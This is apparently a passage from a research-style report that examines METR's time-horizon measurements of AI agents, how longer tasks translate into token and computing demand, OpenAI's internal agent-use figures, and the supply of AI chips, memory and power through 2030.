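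Past growth is also a weak guide to the future, even if the past estimates are right. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to the version 1.1 data. They described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR responds to such doubts by saying that an exponential fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This supports using an exponential to describe past growth, but Moss's forecasts diverge after the data end.

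### The 50% threshold

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that a 50% success rate is too low a bar. He was responding to alarm over METR's result for Mythos, which he gives as 16 hours. He argues that unreliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart based on succeeding only half the time doesn't address it. He also denies that Mythos had outgrown METR's tasks, because it would still have plenty of room to improve if METR required 80% or 95% success.

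METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have.

The 80% figures support that reply less than they seem to. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that they aren't fully independent of the 50% figures, because both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. Getting better at very hard tasks can even lower an agent's 80% horizon, because it makes the fitted curve less steep.

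At higher reliability, the estimated task length depends heavily on the assumed curve. For the imaginary agent with a four-hour horizon, the type of curve METR uses gives a 99% success rate on tasks of about 71 seconds. An exponential decay curve that also gives 50% success at four hours reaches 99% at about three and a half minutes, nearly three times as long. METR's data can show that the tasks agents complete half the time are getting longer, but not how long a task people can give an agent without checking the result.

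The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed threshold makes progress look too slow, because METR requires the same reliability at every task length. Its author prefers to compare agents with people attempting the same tasks. People also fail more often on long tasks, so an agent could match them before it reached a 50% success rate. The author admits that this comparison needs better human data than METR has. Those data are especially scarce for the long tasks where agents are now improving, as version 1.1 has only five measured long tasks.

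### Tidy tasks and work that needs judgment

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Nathan Witkin, writing in the AI publication Transformer, argues that these tasks are too unlike real work and that too many of the human completion times are guesses. METR has pointed to similar exponential growth on other benchmarks, in fields outside software. Witkin replies that those benchmarks have the same faults, since their task times were often guessed too, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. Benchmarks with the same bias could all show similar growth even if it did not hold for ordinary work.

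METR has found some of these problems itself. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This suggests that the growth rate may carry over to messier work even if the horizons don't. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

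Automatic scoring can overstate what agents can do. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 study of code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. All the changes had passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, even though METR's horizon for the best models was by then about a working week.

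The November 2026 update included more open-ended tasks, chosen for their relevance to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

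Models are improving at such work too. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. But we can't calculate a doubling time from these ratings, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain hard to establish trends on tasks without a checkable answer. The tenfold annual growth therefore applies to well-specified tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score.

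## Whether longer tasks mean more computing

Agents' ability to finish longer tasks raises demand for computing only if longer tasks take more tokens than short ones, the new abilities make more work worth delegating at the price of those tokens, and people actually delegate it. METR's latest estimate is that the time horizon, the length of tasks agents can finish, grows tenfold a year, but demand for computing could grow faster or slower.

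OpenAI uses the second link to explain its own business, saying that better models let a company fix a process that once took too much of its specialists' time. OpenAI profits if customers believe this, but the reasoning is sound as long as such work exists. A longer horizon adds little if most of what people want done is short tasks that agents could already do.

### Human time and running time

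A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, and an agent may finish them much sooner. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks from a range of occupations. On the tasks both completed, the agents took 88% less time. At that ratio, a 12-hour task would take an agent less than an hour and a half, though newer models may be faster or slower.

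Running time isn't a good measure of computing either. *AgentTime* (2026) told agents how long to work and recorded how long they took. A set of 666 such runs cost about $3,000 at list prices with OpenAI's Sol and $12,000 with its Astra. An agent can also spend hours waiting for a program to finish while using hardly any tokens.

### How tokens rise with task length

A simple way to express the first link is

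T = k × h^b

Here T is the number of tokens an agent uses on a task, h is the number of hours the task takes a person, and k is the number it uses on a one-hour task. The exponent b determines how fast tokens rise with task length. The table shows the effect of making a task ten times as long.

| b | Tokens per task | Tokens per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
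| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

The last column matters when long tasks replace short ones. A programmer who hands over a ten-day project in one piece, instead of in ten one-day pieces, has delegated the same amount of work. If b is 1, the number of tokens stays the same, and if b is 0.5, the number falls by two thirds. In either case, the longer horizon increases demand only if people delegate more work in total.

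Efficiency gains reduce the computing needed for a given task. By one estimate, better algorithms cut it threefold a year. If computing grows in proportion to task length raised to the power b, then at that rate a task ten times as long, run a year later, would need about the same computing as the original with b at 0.5, 3.3 times as much with b at 1, and 10.5 times as much with b at 1.5.

The way agents work gives a rough idea of b. In the simplest design, every step adds text to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 40-step task involves 820,000 input tokens and a 400-step task 80 million, almost 100 times as many. If the number of steps is proportional to human time, b is then close to 2. But most of that input is repeated text that the provider can read from a cache. Counting only new tokens, the total rises from 40,000 to 400,000,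 and b is 1. Agents can also summarise or discard old text, and once the context stops growing, even the raw token count rises in proportion to the number of steps. Raw counts like OpenRouter's may therefore rise faster with task length than computing does.

Few studies have measured b. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Experts had already estimated how long each problem would take a developer. Problems with longer estimates took more tokens on average, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

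The relationship is loose, but b could still be large. Total demand depends on how fast the average number of tokens rises with task length, which is what b measures. The score of 0.32 measures how well human time predicts the tokens for a single task. A bigger limitation is that only three of the 500 problems were estimated to take people more than four hours, so the study can't show how many tokens a week-long task would take.

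The exponent relating token use to task length may also change as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so token use might rise slowly in that range and faster beyond it.

Bai and colleagues did find large differences in token use that had nothing to do with task length. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Across four runs of the same model on the same problem, the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and agents in the high-token runs often kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Models also used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved, by under half a million for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. People who give agents work near the limit of their abilities will therefore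 use a lot of computing on failures.

### Whether agents' costs rise with their horizons

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that the best agents may be getting more expensive for each hour of human work they replace. If so, part of METR's trend comes from spending more on each task, and agents will be too expensive for many uses when they can first complete tasks of a given length.

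Ord asked METR for its cost data. METR explained that it runs each model until extra tokens stop helping, and often well beyond, so its total spending doesn't show the minimum cost of a given result. Ord then turned to a chart METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which plots the task length each model can manage against the money spent. He looked for the point on each curve where the cost per hour of human work was lowest, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra minute of task length costs more than the last, until more spending barely increases the task length.

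At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with about $120 for human engineers. Near their limits, the models cost far more. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks that it would fail half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both points, though the correlation was weak.

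GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. The cost rose 25-fold for a task 2.7 times as long, which makes the exponent b about 3.3. This figure applies to one model pushed to its limit. It is a poor guide to how computing rises when a better model replaces the old one, because the same two-hour task is well within the new model's range. Ord's comparison between models is more relevant to the trend, but it covers few models. He also suspected that METR's chart overstated the costs of OpenAI's models several-fold, because METR seemed to have estimated them from an older model's price.

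A few months earlier, METR researcher David Rein had given a much lower estimate. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded in September 2025, he said that METR was limiting recent models to about 8 million tokens per task. He thought this cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert, even for long tasks. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, an expert would cost $960 for an eight-hour task, so by Rein's estimate the agent would cost at most $96. Ord's figure for GPT-5 on a two-hour task is $240. Neither had exact costs. Rein said that caching complicated the calculation, and Ord was using provisional prices.

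The token limit also restricts how much extra tokens can contribute to the trend. An agent limited to 8 million tokens can use at most 4 million per hour of human work on a two-hour task and about 0.7 million on a 12-hour task. As long as METR keeps the limit, longer horizons have to come from better models, though those models may use more computing per token. Rein did expect very long tasks to become expensive eventually.

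High costs at release may not last long. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given test score falls 13-fold a year. If the cost of agents' work fell as fast, an agent that cost ten times as much as a person would cost the same as a person after 11 months. As tasks at the limit of agents' abilities cost more, each one uses more computing, which raises demand, but fewer customers are willing to pay for it, which lowers demand.

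### When a person is cheaper

Tokens for ordinary coding tasks cost little. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) looked at problems that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve at every effort setting. At the highest setting, tokens cost an average of $1.24 per problem, or $4.62 including the value of the user's time spent waiting. Users who do something else while the agent works avoid most of that extra cost, and they can run several agents at once.

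People can be cheaper than AI agents for harder work. METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human achieves more on larger ones.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR calculated that a further 1% cut takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. METR then had six models work alone on the problem for up to five days, with budgets of up to $10,000 each.

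GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest and cut the training time by about 1.5%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for roughly 60% of that gain and called the models' work "mostly fiddling with knobs".

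These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do considerably better.

A sensible buyer would stop paying the agent before reaching its expenditure horizon. The agent finds the easy improvements first, so each extra dollar spent on it achieves less. The buyer gets the most by switching to human work as soon as another dollar would achieve more there, even if the agent is still ahead overall. Demand for agents' work on problems like this one is therefore limited, and the limit rises only as the models improve.

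Token counts miss the computing that agents use for experiments. In most of the test's runs, between 70% and 90% of the cost went on chips for these experiments, and the rest on the agents' own tokens. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had 32 chips available at all times. Even so, agents that do research, train models or run simulations need computing beyond what it takes to run the agents themselves.

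### Agent use inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on how people's use of agents changes as the agents improve. The table combines its September and November 2026 reports, with some figures from press accounts of the November report. An agent working day is eight hours of running time.

| Measure | Earlier figures | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
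| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Agent working days per researcher per day | 0.5 (May) | 5.7 |
| Median daily usage at list prices | $600 (mid-August), $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |
| Daily usage at the 90th percentile | $7,000 (mid-August), $11,000 (September) | $23,000 |

The September dollar figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The date for the 0.5 working days comes from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

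Running time at OpenAI rose 11-fold in the five months from May, probably mainly because researchers gave agents more tasks and only partly because the tasks were longer. At tenfold growth a year, METR's horizon would have risen 2.6-fold over the same period. If the delegated tasks had lengthened as quickly, and running time had risen in proportion, researchers would still have had to delegate more than four times as many tasks to produce the 11-fold rise.

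A new model may have caused much of the rise. Median usage stayed around $150 a day from June into July and then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, demand can jump within weeks of a single model improvement.

OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for running models. Monitoring may inflate the running time, since an agent can watch a training run for hours where a person would have checked it occasionally. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

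OpenAI's researchers value the agents. When the company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its people. The choices were hypothetical, but the first answer is striking because researchers in the field compete for chips.

Few other workers are in the same position as OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI supplies their tokens from its own chips, so the list price overstates what the tokens cost the company. At list prices, $2,400 a day is $600,000 over 250 working days, and hardly any employer would pay that for an ordinary programmer's tools. The researchers may also get new models before customers do, and they work mostly on software, where agents are strongest. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said in its September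 report that agent use was growing faster among researchers than in its other teams.

Use is uneven even among the researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few ran many agents while most used them sparingly. In October, use at the 90th percentile was nearly ten times the median. The median therefore understates total use, because the top tenth alone added at least $2,300 a day to the average across all researchers in the organisation.

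### Whether real work lags the benchmark

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that METR's trend greatly exaggerates what agents can do in practice. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts that extend METR's results using a general index of AI capability give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

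Some gap is to be expected because, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, METR's tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely require careful use of a limited resource.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times contractors who are new to the code, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows the work, this difference alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold.

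The slow growth that Naam found also depends on the 80% threshold. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives the rough horizons below. The calculation treats each of the two ranges as a single task length, its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× |
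| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 80% horizon barely moved because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which made the curve less steep. The 50% horizon grew at a rate of about 5× a year, which is rapid but slower than METR's 10×. These figures are very uncertain because there are only two success rates for each month. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data.

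Naam is probably right that agents' abilities in real work are well behind the benchmark, and if they are growing 5× a year against the benchmark's 10×, the gap is widening. On computing demand, though, the best answer to him is that people at OpenAI increased their use of agents 11-fold while the agents were still failing more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Failed attempts also use computing, and unreliable agents can still be useful if someone can check and correct their work. In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

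That answer is weaker for customers outside the AI companies, because they pay for the failures. But their use has also grown quickly. Established large organisations on OpenRouter used about five times as many tokens in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. Unreliability may slow that growth later, because a person who has to check every result can supervise only a limited number of agents.

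## How fast the supply of AI computing is growing

The supply of AI computing is easier to estimate than the demand for it, because a handful of companies make nearly all AI chips and most of them report their revenue. Yet published estimates of supply growth range from 2.3× to 4.6× a year. Some researchers count the chips sold in a quarter, while others count all the chips sold so far. They also measure a chip's capacity differently, either by its arithmetic speed or by how many agents' requests it can serve.

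### Estimating chip sales

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips the company has sold. Revenue from data-centre computing rose from $38.9 billion in the year ending January 2024 to $102.3 billion the following year. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. For the last quarter of 2024, this gives about 680,000 H100 and H200 chips at $25,000 each, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 800,000.

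Amazon puts its Trainium chips in its own data centres, so there is no comparable sales revenue from which to estimate their number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from two data centres that serve Anthropic and held an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Epoch AI guesses that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips in use, which gives a total of about 2.6 million. If the true share was 40%, the total was about 3.3 million.

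Epoch AI totals different chips in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. A Google TPU v5e counts as a fifth of an H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

AI chip sales in Epoch AI's quarterly table rose about 3.5-fold between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, from 394,000 to 1.36 million H100-equivalents. Some of that rise may reflect better coverage, because the table includes AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. Sales of Nvidia's and Google's chips alone rose 2.6-fold.

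### Why sales and stock grow at different rates

Epoch AI is the source of all these growth rates.

| Published | Annual growth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2.3× | Computing power of all Nvidia chips, since 2019 |
| Early 2026 | 3.3× | Computing power sold per quarter, since 2022 |
| May 2026 | 3.4× | Arithmetic capacity |
| May 2026 | 4.1× | Memory bandwidth |
| October 2026 | 2.5× | Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 |
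| November 2026 | 2.6× | 8-bit arithmetic capacity of all chips sold, year to mid-2026 |
| November 2026 | 4.6× | Capacity to serve agents' requests, same year |

The stock is the total of all chips sold so far. If the stock at the start of a year is S and chipmakers sell A during the year, the stock grows by a factor of

1 + A/S

Just after a surge in sales, additions are large compared with the existing stock, so the stock grows quickly. If sales then grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate gradually falls to that rate.

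Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 follow from these estimates. The figures for later years are based on the assumption that annual sales keep growing 2.5× a year.

| Year | Added (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
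| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× |

The 2.7× projected for 2026 is close to the 2.6× that Epoch AI measured for the year to mid-2026.

The 3.4× figure from May is therefore probably too high for the years ahead. It is close to the earlier figure of 3.3×. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI presented the earlier figure as growth in total capacity but had fitted it to quarterly sales since 2022. That period includes 2023, when quarterly sales were growing about 6× a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by the end of July 2026.

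Growth of 2.5× a year also fits buyers' spending. The largest cloud companies had been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5.

Spending has since sped up. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). If performance per dollar kept improving at the same rate, this spending would buy 3.2 times as much computing as a year earlier. It probably won't buy that much, because companies pay for land and buildings well before the chips arrive and memory has become more expensive. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026 from the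 quarter before, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The late-2026 figures may therefore show the growth rate of sales rising again.

### What the newest chips could serve

Epoch AI estimated inference capacity by applying its calculation for a single rack running Kimi K2.6 to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity. The estimate assumes every chip is running and serving users. The last column is a rough adjustment that assumes 70% of the chips are running and half of those are used for inference.

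| Request (input and output tokens) | Output tokens per second, all chips | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 7 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.2 billion |

Other chips add to these totals, and caching would raise the figures for long requests considerably.

Inference needs both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, so whichever grows more slowly limits output in the long run. In Epoch AI's model, arithmetic capacity grows 3.4× a year and memory bandwidth 4.1×, and projected inference capacity grows about 3.4× a year for both short and long requests. If arithmetic capacity now grows closer to 2.5× a year, inference capacity for a fixed model and request length should also grow about 2.5× a year in the long run.

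Capacity has grown much faster for agents' requests, which consist mostly of cached text. Epoch AI's November index rates chips on requests with 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones, so memory and the links between chips matter more. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* estimates that this capacity grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, with a 90% range of 4.2× to 5.1×. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, accounted for about 73% of this capacity but only 50% of peak arithmetic.

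That pace is unlikely to last. Epoch AI calculates that one GB300 serves eight times as many of these requests as an H200 from the previous generation, but moving to Rubin, the next generation, raises capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the stock had grown 4.6-fold, which suggests that growth is already starting to slow.

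### Chips sold and chips running

A chip can spend months in a server factory or a half-finished building after its maker has recorded the sale. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and said later that year that it took weeks. If the average chip started running one quarter after its sale, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the delay was two quarters, 12 million were running. When sales grow faster, a larger share of chips is still waiting to be installed, because a larger share was sold recently.

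The electrical capacity of data centres is a separate check, because it depends on buildings and power connections rather than sales. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. This capacity roughly tripled each year, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that computing power quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

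The largest sites are easy to follow, although satellite images and permits can't show how many chips a finished building holds. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis held the record in November 2026, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site passes that level first, the record's doubling time between those two dates will have been almost 11 months.

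### Chip factories and packaging

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, was running its most advanced factories at full capacity in spring 2026. It plans $60–64 billion in capital spending for the year and expects sales to rise 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

AI computing has grown much faster than TSMC's total sales because chip designs have improved and factories have switched from other products to AI chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could convert that capacity to AI. As AI takes a larger share of output, less capacity is left to convert, and growth depends more on new factories.

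TSMC's suppliers and rivals have been cautious too. Between 2024 and 2026 the five biggest cloud companies tripled their capital spending, while a group of about 50 makers of chips, servers and other data-centre equipment raised theirs by only 50%, according to Hindustan Times.

New TSMC factories will add little before late 2027. A second plant in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, and one in Japan in 2028, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Another plant, in Tainan, is due in the first half of 2028, according to the site's article *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). Until then, most of the increase has to come from existing factories. TSMC expects to more than double the output of its newest process, 2-nanometre, in 2027, and is converting machines from an older process to the heavily used 3-nanometre one.

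After fabrication, a packaging plant joins the processor to its memory on a single base. TSMC's method, CoWoS, is still customers' first choice, and the company says it will provide enough capacity. But AI chips need ever larger packages. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the area its machines can print in one exposure, and plans a version 14 times that area in 2028 that can hold 20 stacks of memory, according to 聯合新聞網. Larger packages use more packaging capacity per chip, so computing power could grow much faster than the number of finished packages.

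### High-bandwidth memory

Memory appears to be the tightest limit on supply in late 2026. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Customers have asked SK Hynix, the leading supplier, for more than twice as much HBM as it can ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Long-term contracts already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

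SK Hynix benefits when customers believe memory is scarce, because worried customers may order more than they need. Its operating margin was 80% in the third quarter. However, Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia cut the planned memory bandwidth of its Vera Rubin system by 13% so that more of the available high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would qualify. A shortage can therefore reduce the performance of each chip as well as the number of chips.

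SK Hynix planned to start making HBM wafers at a new plant in February 2026 and to open another plant at Yongin in February 2027, three months ahead of schedule (HotHardware, *SK Hynix Accelerates New Fab Timeline As AI Memory Demand Surges*). In June it brought the timetable for the whole Yongin site forward by 12 years, but even that won't meet the demand it expects from AI (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

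TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026) reports that South Korea's government wants to double the country's memory production capacity within five years, with investment from SK Hynix and Samsung. That is only about 15% growth a year. HBM output can grow faster if manufacturers make less memory for phones and PCs, and newer factories can fit more data on each wafer, but neither could sustain anything close to 2.5× growth a year. Samsung has also been wary of building too much. PC Gamer's *'We have to support memory consumption for AI infrastructure'* quotes it telling investors in 2025 that it would protect long-term profits and limit the risk of oversupply.

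### Power and local opposition

The 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026 would draw more than 10 GW for the chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Energy efficiency has improved about 1.34× a year, according to a study of AI supercomputers cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that rate, the 83 million H100-equivalents projected above for 2027 would need roughly 30 GW, about three times as much as those sold by January 2026. Cooling and other equipment would add to this.

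Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but some electrical equipment takes longer to arrive. AI Central's *Unforeseen Consequences* (2026) says that transformers can take up to five years to arrive and that projects joining the queue for grid power in 2026 can't realistically expect it before 2030. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity.

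Local opposition is also growing. By one count, protests and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. AI Central reports that 75 projects worth $130 billion stalled in the first quarter of 2026. Many of these may go ahead later or elsewhere. In April, Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it. More than ten other states were considering similar measures. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election in which many candidates campaigned against data centres.

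| Limit | Time to add capacity | When more is due |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factories | 2 to 3 years | Arizona late 2027, Tainan and Japan 2028 |
| Memory | Several years for a new site | Yongin from February 2027 |
| Gigawatt data centres | About 2 years | Hyperion at 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028 |
| Transformers and grid power | Up to 5 years | 2030 or later for requests made in 2026 |

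For the industry as a whole, chips and memory seem to be limiting supply more than power is. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said in spring 2026 that there weren't enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. TSMC later sent teams to the United States to check on construction and electricity, and its chairman said in October that cloud providers were ready for more chips. TSMC wouldn't want to discourage orders, but it also has good reason to check, because its factories could end up idle if the data centres weren't ready. Power could become the main limit from about 2027 or 2028 if chip output keeps growing 2.5× a year, because the data centres for those chips would have needed land, permits and grid connections years in advance.

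Funding may also limit growth. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, so they depend on lenders and shareholders for the rest.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Most published forecasts cover one part of the supply chain, such as spending or memory. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, uses Epoch AI data to make a broader forecast.

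| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI (May 2026) | Inference capacity grows 3.4× a year until 2032 |
| Satariano and colleagues | 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, up from 20 million in August 2026 |
| OpenAI (internal) | Its data centres reach at least 10 GW or so in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025 |
| Bank of America | Cloud companies' capital spending rises from $851 billion in 2026 to $1.15 trillion in 2027 |
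| UBS | Memory stays scarce until at least the second quarter of 2028 |
| SK Hynix | Memory stays scarce through 2030 |

The forecast of 200 million chips may start from an outdated number. Its starting figure of 20 million matches Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. If the figure came from that estimate, doubling every nine months from the end of 2025 gives 320 million by the end of 2028, close to the 345 million in the stock projection above.

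Bank of America's figures imply slower growth. Spending would rise 35% in 2027. With performance per dollar improving 49%, companies could add about twice as much computing as in 2026, rather than 2.5 times as much. TechCentral reported the bank's figures in the summer, before spending jumped in the third quarter. In November, analysts expected the five largest companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027.

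Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into large ones over several years. Between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030, capacity would grow about 450-fold at 3.4× a year but only about 100-fold at 2.5×. SK Hynix's forecast makes the higher rate hard to believe unless models come to need far less memory per unit of computing.

Forecasts of spending have been accurate or too low. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies quadrupled after GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In May 2026, Epoch AI expected this spending to keep growing about 70% a year, but growth had reached 118% by the third quarter. TSMC raised its planned 2026 spending from about $55 billion in the spring to at least $60 billion by October.

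The largest data centres have also grown faster than past trends suggested. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) drew on a dataset of more than 500 systems and found that the computing power of the leading ones was growing 2.5× a year. At that rate, the record would have risen from 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 to about 1 million by November 2026, but it reached 1.5 million.

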